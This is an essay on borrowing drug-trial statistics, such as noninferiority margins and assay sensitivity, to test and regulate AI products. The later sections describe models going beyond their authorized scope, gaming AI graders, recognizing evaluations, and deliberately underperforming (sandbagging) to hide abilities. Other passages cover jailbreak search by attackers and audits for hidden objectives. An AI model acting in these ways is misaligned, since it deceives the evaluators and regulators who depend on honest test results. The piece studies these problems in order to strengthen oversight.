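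Demanding a perfect record can keep out good products. If the dosing AI caused an overdose in 1 patient in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without one. After a single overdose, the developer would need about 47,000 cases in total to show that the rate is below the limit, so the plan should specify in advance how many cases the developer may add.

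Comparing two rare rates takes far more data than setting an absolute bound with the rule of three. If pharmacists and the AI each cause an overdose in 1 patient in 10,000, the developer would have to observe about 87 overdoses in total to have a good chance of ruling out that the AI doubles the rate. That would take roughly 437,000 patients in each group.

Researchers sometimes plan both for seeing no cases of a rare harm and for seeing a few. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients who received methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few liver problems, so they added a comparison group to help tell whether the drug was responsible.

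The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent and representative of the product's actual use. Thirty thousand slightly reworded versions of one prescription are not independent cases, and neither are repeated runs of one task.

Adversarial users violate both assumptions. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in a million. It would probably pass a test of 30,000 ordinary requests. But an attacker tries variations until one works, then reuses it or posts it online for others. The harm rate then depends on how hard people search for such requests and how quickly the developer blocks them, and passing the test puts no bound on either.

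### From 275 million miles to Waymo's crash record

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Americans died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

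Estimating the death rate of self-driving cars to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

Companies have since logged many more miles carrying paying passengers, and researchers can compare injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team at the robotaxi company Waymo, did so in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted crashes through January 2025 of Waymo cars with no human driver. They compared these with a benchmark for human drivers, based on crashes in the same areas, on similar types of road and with similar vehicles.

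Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% interval: 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death were also significantly less common, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government, but people don't report every minor crash to the police. The researchers therefore raised the human injury rate in the benchmark to account for unreported crashes, which American officials estimate are about a third of all injury crashes. This adjustment favors the company and can reasonably be questioned, but the reduction at intersections would still be about 94% without it.

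Another objection is that the benchmark is the average driver, not a careful one, and that many people drive old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined the effect of car age in a 2024 study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so car age explains little of the gap. The study did not isolate sober, attentive drivers, so it doesn't show whether Waymo would meet Britain's "careful and competent" standard.

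Waymo researchers took part in both studies, but the crash reports are public and insurance claims provide a second source. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars were in fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in these cities. The evidence doesn't cover snow or country roads, and a software update could introduce a fault that wasn't present in the earlier miles.

Deaths are much harder to compare. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that Waymo had not driven far enough to show a lower death rate. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a record of no deaths or one death is almost no evidence of whether Waymo's death rate is lower. Waymo has since driven more than twice that distance. A large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but an unusual fault could kill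 people without changing the injury rate much.

### When there is too little harm to count

One alternative is to count precursor events, which are errors or near misses that sometimes lead to harm. For the dosing AI, these could be dangerous orders. If nurses stop 49 out of 50, dangerous orders are 50 times as common as overdoses, and the developer could rule out a doubling with about 8,750 patients per group instead of 437,000.

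But nurses might trust the AI more than they trust pharmacists and stop only 40 of its 50 dangerous orders. The AI could then issue no more dangerous orders than pharmacists and still cause ten times as many overdoses. A regulator who relies on precursors such as dangerous orders needs evidence that they lead to harm equally often with the AI and with the alternative.

Precursors are also useful as warnings, even when nobody can convert them into a rate of harm. For example, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, which gave regulators reason to act without waiting for a car to hit a child. Waymo recalled the software in late 2025.

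Stress tests produce more failures by concentrating on difficult cases, much as the FDA did when it asked for sicker patients. Suppose 1% of prescriptions are difficult, for example because the patient has failing kidneys, and the AI makes dangerous errors only on those. If it makes none on 3,000 difficult prescriptions, its rate of dangerous errors is probably below 1 in 1,000 for difficult prescriptions, and so below 1 in 100,000 for all prescriptions. Testing on randomly chosen prescriptions would take 300,000 cases to establish the same limit.

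The weakness of testing only difficult cases is that it assumes easy cases are safe. Developers can write tests only for difficulties that someone has imagined, so regulators should also require tests on a random sample of ordinary cases. Outside testers who try to make the product fail may find problems the developer missed, but finding none doesn't show how often the product causes harm.

With staged exposure, the regulator lets more people use the product only as evidence accumulates. After n cases without harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3/n. At that rate, a next stage with ten times as many cases could cause about 30 harms, while one with twice as many could cause about six. A regulator can use this calculation to decide how fast to expand the product's use.

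Small early stages can miss harms that take years to appear. They can also miss harms that depend on scale, such as one faulty update reaching every hospital on the same night, or attacks that begin only once a product is popular.

A regulator can also set an absolute limit, such as no more than one overdose per 100,000 patients, whatever the pharmacists' rate. This makes sense when nobody knows the comparator's rate, or when the comparator is too dangerous to serve as a standard. The regulator then doesn't need a second group, but proving a rate below 1 in 100,000 still takes about 300,000 cases without an overdose. An absolute limit also doesn't show whether patients would be better off with the product. If pharmacists cause ten overdoses per 100,000 patients, a limit of one would rule out an AI that causes two.

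When even one case of a harm would be too many, regulators can't wait to count cases before judging whether the AI is safe. They have to ask what physically or technically prevents the harm. For example, a drug pump that cannot deliver more than a safe dose prevents the AI from causing an overdose through the pump, even if it gives an order no tester thought of. The developer still has to show that the pump's limit works, that it is right for each patient, and that staff can't bypass it by giving the drug another way.

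## Showing that the test could have detected a difference

A developer can choose the right comparator, a strict margin and a sensible harm limit, and still pass with a poor product because the test could not distinguish it from a good one. Suppose a hospital compares two X-ray programs using only images of large, obvious tumors. Both programs find every tumor and the confidence interval is narrow, but the hospital still does not know which program finds small tumors.

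A test that could not have detected a difference lacks assay sensitivity. According to the international guideline E10, which the FDA also publishes, a finding of superiority proves that the trial could detect a difference. A finding of noninferiority does not prove this, so the company has to prove it separately.

### The three grounds

The FDA accepts that a trial had assay sensitivity on three grounds:

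- Past trials regularly showed that the comparator works.
- The new trial resembles those past trials.
- The researchers ran the new trial well enough that their mistakes didn't hide a difference.

A few successes among many past trials are not enough to show that a new trial could have detected a difference. Researchers ran more than 30 trials of beta blockers, a class of heart drug, in heart attack survivors, but only a small number showed a significant improvement in survival or another cardiovascular benefit. A company that used a beta blocker as its comparator therefore couldn't assume that the beta blocker would have beaten a placebo in that trial.

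To judge whether a new trial resembles earlier ones, the FDA looks at the patients, their other treatments, the dose of the comparator, the definition of the outcome and the analysis. Some differences appear only in the results. Under E10, an unusually high or low cure rate on the old antibiotic is a warning that the new trial differed from earlier ones in some important way. The same check works for AI. If an approved X-ray program normally finds 90% of tumors but finds 99% in the new test, the images were probably too easy.

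An AI regulator can ask whether the test has repeatedly distinguished the approved system from something worse, whether the cases, users, tools and grading are the same as before, and whether anything went wrong that would make the two systems look alike. Many developers will struggle to show that a test has a good record, because AI tests go out of date so quickly. A benchmark from 2024 may already be useless, whereas drug companies can sometimes rely on trials from decades ago. AI regulators will therefore often need evidence from the new test itself that it could have detected a difference.

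### Why mistakes can help the new product

In the imaginary disease from earlier, the old drug cures 40% of patients and placebo cures 30%. A useless new drug would also cure 30%. A careful trial with 1,000 patients in each group would find a shortfall of about 10 points, with an interval from about 6 to 14, so the drug would fail even with the widest possible margin, 10 points.

Now suppose half of the patients on the old drug stop taking their pills early and get no benefit, so only 35% of all the patients assigned to that drug recover. The measured shortfall is 5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 9, so the useless drug passes.

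In a superiority trial, the same lapse would hurt the company. If its drug cured 40% of the patients who took it but half the patients stopped taking it, the measured benefit over placebo would fall from 10 points to 5. With 500 patients in each group, a 5-point difference would not be enough to show that the drug works.

The FDA warns that one of the usual safeguards can make it easier for a treatment to falsely pass a noninferiority trial. Analysts normally count every patient in the group to which the researchers assigned them, even if the patient never took the treatment. This prevents a company from dropping patients who did badly, and it makes a superiority trial harder to pass.

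Tests of AI agents have a similar problem. If a server failure stops a fifth of each agent's runs, and the developer counts those runs as failures, the measured gap between the agents shrinks by a fifth. Leaving those runs out restores the gap, but a run should still count as a failure if the agent itself crashed the test machine.

Some mistakes make a noninferiority trial harder to pass, so companies have a strong reason to prevent them. Imprecise measurement, for example, adds random variation and widens the confidence interval. Companies have less reason to look for mistakes that bring the two averages closer together, so regulators should concentrate on those.

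### How a 6-point deficit becomes 4.2

Suppose a new X-ray program finds six fewer tumors in every 100 than the approved program, and the regulator has set a margin of 5 points. The new program should fail. But 30% of the test images come from a public collection that both developers used in training, so both programs get those images right whatever their real ability. Only the other 70% can show a difference:

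measured deficit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 points

This is below the margin, so the new program will pass if the test is large enough. If the two programs give different results on a tenth of the images, the new one has about a one-in-eight chance of passing with 1,000 images, 72% with 10,000 and 95% with 20,000. More images of the same kind make the wrong decision more likely, because the confidence interval narrows around 4.2 instead of 6.

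In general, if a share d of the items can't separate good systems from bad ones, a large enough test with margin M will tend to pass any system whose true deficit is below M / (1 − d), or about 7.1 points in this example. The regulator could compensate by cutting the margin to 3.5 points, but usually nobody knows d. Removing the useless items is better, if someone identifies them before seeing the new system's results.

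Easy items belong in the test if they also occur in practice. Suppose 30% of the tumors in real hospitals are so large that any program finds them, and the test has the same share. A program that misses six more than its comparator in every 100 of the other tumors then misses 4.2 more per 100 overall, which is the true difference in those hospitals. A test with a larger share of easy tumors understates that difference.

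### Leaked answers and perfect scores

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, shows how a widely used test can lose its value. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, and automated checks determine whether its repair works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers filter faulty problems out of an older one.

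In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had used one model, GPT-5, to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification code.

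OpenAI had become suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting that its description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it already had this detail from information about a later release of the software.

Leaked test answers can distort a comparison in either direction. They hide a difference between two models if both have seen them, but if only the new model has, it may score as well as a model that is actually better. Safety tests have the same weakness. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that a model trained to resist attacks looks more robust when researchers test it on prompts from the dataset it was trained on, or a similar one.

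OpenAI switched to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new test items periodically, for example every quarter. A regulator could go further and keep its items private until the test. Outsiders could not then check them for mistakes, so the regulator would need its own reviewers.

A test can also become too easy to detect a difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Two models that score 100% on ExploitBench might differ greatly in how well they attack better-defended targets. A developer therefore couldn't use this test to show that its new model was no better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra, because no model can score higher than 100%.

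### Graders that make mistakes

Bad grading can shrink a difference even when every item is sound. Suppose an automated grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If p is the share of answers that are really correct, then:

measured score = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

A true gap of 6 points becomes 4.2 again.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly in the automated checks. In 35.5%, the checks accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the checks for one problem required a function name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features that the description didn't specify.

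Flaws are probably less common in the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose 138 that models often fail. But 59.4% of those 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the leading models may have had little room to improve except by remembering the answers.

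The formula assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes about both systems, which may not be true when the grader is an AI. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else. This is one user's impression, not a measurement. A regulator can check for this by having people regrade a random sample of each system's answers.

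### Test setups that change the score

The software that connects a model to a test, often called a harness, can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted one, it also retains its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

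GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz, and 100% in the adapted one, as Faisal (2026) also reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. The model still had to solve the games, so Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the setup for GPT-6 Astra's higher score. Still, a developer could create or hide a large difference between two models by choosing a different setup for each.

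Using the same setup for both models doesn't solve the whole problem. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning effort GPT-6 Astra used:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Reducing the effort from maximum to medium lowered the model's score by 24 points in the standard setup, but by only 0.2 points in the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in the standard setup and by 0.1 in the adapted one. A developer who wanted to show that a lower-effort version was noninferior could use the adapted setup and be almost guaranteed to pass.

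Whether that pass would be justified depends on the model's job. If the job were to solve these games with the adapted setup, the lower-effort version would be good enough. But if the games stand in for harder work, the adapted setup has made them too easy to reveal a difference. A regulator judging performance should require tests with the setup customers will use, on tasks as hard as theirs. For a dangerous ability, it should require tests with the strongest setup a capable attacker could build.

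### Testers who don't get the most out of a model

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored poorly because of its setup. The two settings retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but Sol solved all six with the new settings. If the game had been a test for a dangerous skill, the leaderboard would have suggested that none of the models had it.

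Small technical mistakes can have the same effect when testers try to break a model's safeguards. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with minor changes to the software. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of harmful requests with the model's standing instructions included, and on 47% without them. In an experiment on an older Llama model, mishandling an invisible space character cut the success rate by 28%. A developer with a similar bug in its attack software might report that a new model was no easier to attack than the old one, only because the attack hardly worked on either.

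Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, though these signs don't prove that it changed its behavior (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A model could act more cautiously in a test than in real use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability (called sandbagging). In either case, a more dangerous model could look no worse than its predecessor.

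Sandbagging is harder to correct for than useless test items or a careless grader. Those shrink the measured difference by a proportion that researchers can estimate, but a sandbagging model can hide any amount of its ability. Drugs can't do this, so drug trial methods offer no direct remedy.

### Adding a group without AI

One way to check a test is to include a difference it should detect. Drug researchers can do this with a three-arm trial, in which some patients receive the new drug, some the comparator and some a placebo. If the comparator beats the placebo, the trial could distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one. Under E10, the placebo group can be smaller than the others, so fewer patients go without an active drug.

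For software that helps radiologists, the third group would be radiologists working without any such software. Researchers can use stored X-rays, so no patient has to go without the software's help. A live test raises the same ethical problem as a placebo trial if the approved software prevents serious harm.

The difference in this control may be too large to be informative. In the triage example, 83 of 100 critically ill patients got timely treatment when competent nurses triaged them, but only 40 did with no triage. Even a crude test would detect a gap of 43 patients, but it could still miss a shortfall of five.

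### Adding a system with a known weakness

To check that the test can detect a difference of the right size, testers can make the approved X-ray program worse by slightly more than the margin and put it through the whole test, which it should fail. They have to measure how much performance it lost separately, on reliable images that are new to both versions.

The testers also have to choose a realistic weakness. In the example with the leaked images, an older, weaker version of the approved program that had trained on the same images would be a better control than deleting 6% of the program's correct findings at random. The older version would still do well on the leaked images, so its measured deficit would be too small, and the testers would discover the problem. With random deletion, some of the lost findings would be on the leaked images, so the test would show the full 6-point loss and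 appear sound.

A single weakened system isn't enough to estimate how often the test detects weakened systems. Even if the test detects 20 out of 20, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95% would take 59 detections without a miss. The weakened systems should also have different weaknesses, because a test that detects poor performance on blurred images may miss poor performance on children.

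### Adding a model known to be dangerous

Tests for harm need a different control. According to E10, a company that wants to show that its drug does not cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include in the trial a treatment that does cause it. Otherwise, a low rate in every group could mean that the researchers failed to notice the side effect. For AI, the equivalent is a model known to have the dangerous ability or tendency.

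When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from a test it had built of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model run without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra's result is more credible because the test detected the behavior so often in Sol. But Sol's result can't show whether Astra behaved well because it recognized the test.

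Researchers have also trained faults into models to see whether testers could find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. One model and four teams are too few to estimate a general detection rate, but the experiment suggests that outside testers need more access than customers get.

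The results for deliberate underperformance were worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and a second team could not reliably tell which. Further training consistently brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so improvement didn't prove that a model had underperformed deliberately.

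These faults were artificial, and one that arises on its own could be easier or harder to find. Still, if testers can't identify models that their colleagues trained to underperform, a regulator shouldn't accept their assurance that a new model isn't underperforming. Testers also have to store a dangerous model securely, and sometimes the safest choice will be an older model with a weaker form of the ability.

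### Checking the graders and the testers

Testers can check how well graders work by planting errors. Suppose they add 50 answers with known mistakes and the graders notice 40. The graders then accept about 20% of wrong answers, and the testers can use this rate to estimate how much the grading shrinks the measured differences. They should also add answers known to be correct, to find out how many the graders reject. The main weakness of this method is that invented mistakes are often more obvious than real ones.

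Graders shouldn't know which system produced an answer, because someone who expects the new system to do well may overlook its mistakes. They may still recognize a system by its writing style, and hiding its identity doesn't remove every bias. E10 warns that doctors who know every patient is on a potentially active drug may tend to read blood pressures as normal. Graders who believe that both AI systems are good could be lenient in the same way. Knowing that some answers come from a weakened system gives them a reason to stay alert.

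Independent testers have less reason than the developer to overlook faults in a test that help the product pass. But they usually depend on the developer for access and information, and a team that finds nothing in two days of limited access has provided little evidence that the product has no problems. The regulator should therefore set a minimum for the testers' access and time, and should not let the developer choose which team's results to submit.

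### What to require before accepting "no difference found"

A regulator should presume that a test was too weak to find a difference until the developer shows otherwise. For the X-ray program, the developer would have to submit:

- the results of every earlier use of the test with the approved program, including those that found no difference
- the source and age of the images, the results of a search for leaks, and the share of images on which better and worse programs usually get the same result
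- the exact setup for each program, with reasons why it matches real use
- the number of weakened versions tested, how much worse each one was, and how many failed as they should
- the graders' error rates for each program, from planted errors and regraded answers
- a list of all failed, repeated and excluded runs, with reasons decided before anyone saw the results

The weakened versions are the most useful item on this list because they can expose problems with the images, the setup and the grading at once. If versions that are worse by more than the margin regularly pass, the regulator should disregard the new program's pass, even if everything else is in order. The program may still be good, but the developer needs a better test to show it.

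When no suitable weakened version exists, the regulator can rely on the grounds that the FDA uses for drugs, which are a strong past record, a closely similar new test and careful conduct. These may be enough for a product whose mistakes staff can easily notice and correct.

To rule out a dangerous ability in a new model that may recognize tests, the regulator should also require a control that has the ability and a report of any signs that the new model recognized the test. It should also require independent testers with deep access to try to bring out the new model's full abilities. If doubt remains, the regulator should require safeguards strong enough for a model more capable than its test results suggest.

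## Deciding on the evidence and setting conditions

Once a regulator trusts the test, it has to turn the result into a decision. The table shows five results that a competing tool might get when compared with the approved AI tool from the earlier example, which finds 90% of patients with a certain disease. M1 is again 6 percentage points and M2 is 3. The cases follow ones that the FDA illustrates for drugs, but the figures in the table are invented.

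| Patients with the disease per group | Found by approved tool / new tool | 95% interval for the shortfall, in points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 90% / 90% | −1.8 to 1.8 | Approve, if the tool also meets its harm limits |
| 720 | 90% / 90% | −3.1 to 3.1 | A matter of judgment |
| 1,000 | 90% / 88% | −0.7 to 4.7 | Refuse as a replacement for the approved tool |
| 400 | 90% / 87% | −1.4 to 7.4 | Refuse |
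| 10,000 | 90% / 88% | 1.1 to 2.9 | Approve only with the shortfall disclosed |

Even the clear pass in the top row doesn't guarantee approval. The EMA says in its draft that meeting the margin does not automatically lead to a favorable decision, because the regulator still has to weigh safety and the quality of the trial.

In the near miss, the developer has ruled out losing more than 52% of M1, but the requirement was 50%. The FDA gives a nearly identical example of a result it may accept, because M2 is a matter of judgment and the upper end of the interval is still far below M1. But if near misses usually pass, developers will plan for a margin of 3.1 points instead of 3. A regulator should want another reason for leniency, and should first check that the approved tool found its usual 90%. The EMA considers such checks especially important when a result is close to the margin.

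The upper end is 4.7 points, so the new tool is probably better than clinicians working alone, but it may lose most of the approved tool's advantage over them. The regulator could still approve it for hospitals that can't get the approved tool. A larger test might not help the developer much. If the new tool really finds 88% of cases, the developer would need about 20,500 patients per group for a 90% chance of passing.

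When the upper end is above M1, the new tool may be no better than unaided clinicians. The FDA says accepting this result would be as unusual as accepting a placebo trial that found no significant benefit.

In the last row, the new tool passes even though it misses between 11 and 29 more patients per 1,000 than the approved tool. EFSPI, the drug-industry statisticians' federation, complained that the same results could make a drug both inferior and noninferior. M2 was meant to limit a possible loss, but here the loss is close to certain. The regulator should ask what patients get in return and require the developer to state the shortfall in the instructions for use. It should also refuse to let this tool serve as the comparator for the next tool.

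### Changes that void a claim

These decisions assume that the developer fixed the margin before anyone saw results. The EMA strongly discourages changing the margin later because companies will find it very hard to prove that the data didn't influence the change.

Setting the margin late is only one problem with turning a failed superiority test into a noninferiority claim. The EMA points out that the comparator may also be unsuitable and that lapses in trial conduct matter more for the new claim. Suppose a developer tests whether radiologists find more tumors with its program than with the approved one, but most of the radiologists ignore both programs and the test finds no difference. That result is poor evidence of noninferiority, because the programs could appear equal simply because few radiologists used them.

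A regulator should also reject a claim if the developer changed the outcome measure, the graders, the test setup or the model after seeing results, or left out hospitals where the product did badly. The FDA likewise rejects statistical adjustments that analysts devise while analyzing the trial. Someone who doesn't know which product gave which answer should correct genuine mistakes, such as a wrong answer in the key, and the developer should report the result with and without the correction.

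Developers can also cheat, sometimes unintentionally, by adding cases until the product passes. If a developer checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first pass, the chance of wrongly passing a tool exactly at the margin rises from 2.5% to about 7%. Regulators disagree on how much flexibility is safe. The FDA recommends monitoring the total number of events, without looking at which group they occurred in, and enlarging the trial if there are too few. The EMA warns that even this can substantially raise the error rate in noninferiority trials, and wants companies to avoid it unless they use special statistical methods.

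The regulator may tighten the margin after the data are in, but the developer may not loosen it. The FDA may reduce M1 after a trial if the patients turn out to differ from those in the earlier trials. The EMA says a margin may no longer be appropriate if the comparator performed differently than expected.

A developer whose claim is void can still use the results to plan a new test, with a margin fixed in advance and cases that nobody has used before.

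### What to register, and who should hold the data

Before the first case, the developer should file a dated plan with the regulator. The EMA asks drug companies to specify much of this in advance, and an AI plan also needs details of the software:

- the comparator, the outcome, the margin and harm limits, with the past studies behind them and how the developer chose those studies
- the exact version and setup of both products
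- the source and number of cases, and the groups of patients to report separately
- the statistical method, the order of the tests and any planned early looks at the data
- the treatment of missing results, failed runs and users who switch products

Switching between systems during a trial is easy to overlook, and it can hide a new AI's shortfall. Suppose nurses distrust a new triage AI and go back to the approved system for 40% of the patients assigned to the new one. If analysts count everyone assigned to the new AI as having been triaged by it, a true shortfall of 5 patients per 100 will be measured as 3. The EMA says analysts should not count patients who switch to the comparator as if they had stayed on the new treatment. It also advises against routinely dropping patients whose treatment departed from the plan, which in this trial would probably remove the hardest cases. With this much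 switching, the trial may be impossible to interpret.

Registration protects drug trials partly because trials are expensive. A company can't secretly run ten trials of a heart attack drug and submit the best result, but an AI developer can run a benchmark ten times in a day. If a product that should fail has a 2.5% chance of passing each time, ten independent attempts give it a 22% chance of passing at least once.

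The developer shouldn't hold the test cases. For tests on stored data, a laboratory chosen by the regulator could keep the cases and the correct answers. The developer would hand over a frozen copy of its product, confirm on practice cases that it runs properly, and pay a fee to the regulator, so the laboratory doesn't depend on the developer for income. The laboratory would run the registered test once and give the regulator every output, so the regulator can repeat the calculations. In a live trial, hospitals have to collect the data, and only a committee with no stake in the product should see results before the trial ends.

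In *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman (2026) opposes requiring outside certification of medical AI, partly because rural health systems might be unable to afford the outside advice. That objection is weaker if the developer pays for one outside test per product. Coleman prefers voluntary software that warns a doctor when a patient's image looks unlike those used to develop and test the AI. Such a warning would be useful, but it can't show whether the AI is better than the alternative.

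### Accepting a weaker product for another benefit

The FDA may allow a wider M2 for a drug with another advantage, but the EMA does not let a company widen the margin at the planning stage based on an expected advantage. The company should instead register the advantage as a separate claim and prove it, and the regulator then weighs it against any loss of benefit. The EMA also objects to choosing a margin merely because a trial of practical size could meet it, whereas the FDA accepts practicality as one consideration.

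The EMA's approach suits AI better because developers can easily promise savings before a test, and whether patients benefit from those savings depends on how hospitals use the money.

Suppose 100 people in a region have the disease. With the approved tool, the region can afford to scan 70 of them, and the tool finds 63, or 90% of those scanned. A much cheaper tool finds only 86% of the patients scanned but lets the region scan 90, so it finds about 77. The cheaper tool is better for the region overall, but the benefit goes to other patients, while about three of those it misses would have been found with the approved tool. If the region keeps the savings instead of scanning more people, the cheaper tool finds only 60 patients.

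The regulator should decide how much loss is tolerable, rather than the developer, which gains from a wider margin. It should first hear from the patients who would bear the loss, and the EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. Price is harder to weigh, because a safety regulator has no special competence to decide how a health service should spend its budget. It can publish the expected loss in patients and leave the ministry or insurer to decide whether the savings justify it, but no saving can justify a margin wider than M1.

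### The record of early drug approvals

A regulator that finds the evidence promising but incomplete can approve a product on condition that the developer supplies the rest. The FDA has done this since 1992 through accelerated approval. A drug for a serious disease can go on sale because it improves a surrogate measure, such as tumor size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

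Some of these drugs have become essential. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* gives pembrolizumab for advanced melanoma as an example. The follow-up has been much less impressive. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, of which 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its planned completion date, and four were between five and nearly 12 years late.

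A study by Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues found a higher rate of delay because it also counted trials that had finished late. Of 100 trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late, according to HCPLive. Eglovitch reported in *Study* (2023) that companies faced few consequences. Patients and insurers kept paying for drugs with overdue trials. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion on them from 2018 to 2021, AJMC (2025) reported.

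Withdrawing a drug has also been slow. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 31 accelerated approvals for cancer that had been withdrawn by August 2025. In 23 of these, the original evidence came from trials with no comparison group, and withdrawal took five years on average. This doesn't prove that trials without a comparison group lead to more withdrawals, because many successful cancer drugs also started with such trials.

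BioPharma Dive lists changes in standard treatment and drug ownership among the main causes of delay, so not every delay was the company's fault. But once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it, and the company has less to gain from finishing. FDA cancer officials have therefore advised companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval, according to CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*.

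Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act has allowed the FDA to require that a drug's confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The act also requires companies to report on the trial's progress about every six months and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. In a January 2025 report quoted by Pharmacy Times (2025), the inspector general said that confirmatory trials had been "limited in execution" as a safeguard. Much of that record predates the new powers, so it is too early to tell how well they work.

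AI products would have the same problem. After a hospital has bought a program and reorganized its work around it, few radiologists will volunteer to work without it for a trial.

### Recalls of AI devices without clinical validation

AI medical devices often reach the US market without any reported test on patients or their data. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined whether those devices were recalled more often. They matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with recall records from November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these.

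About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

The association doesn't show that validation would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on public FDA summaries, which may omit tests that companies ran. Recalls also depend on someone detecting a fault, so a bad program that nobody checks may never be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, possibly because they rushed products to market, as the researchers suggest, or because more users meant more chances to notice a fault. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the US health department said it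 could not confirm the study's numbers.

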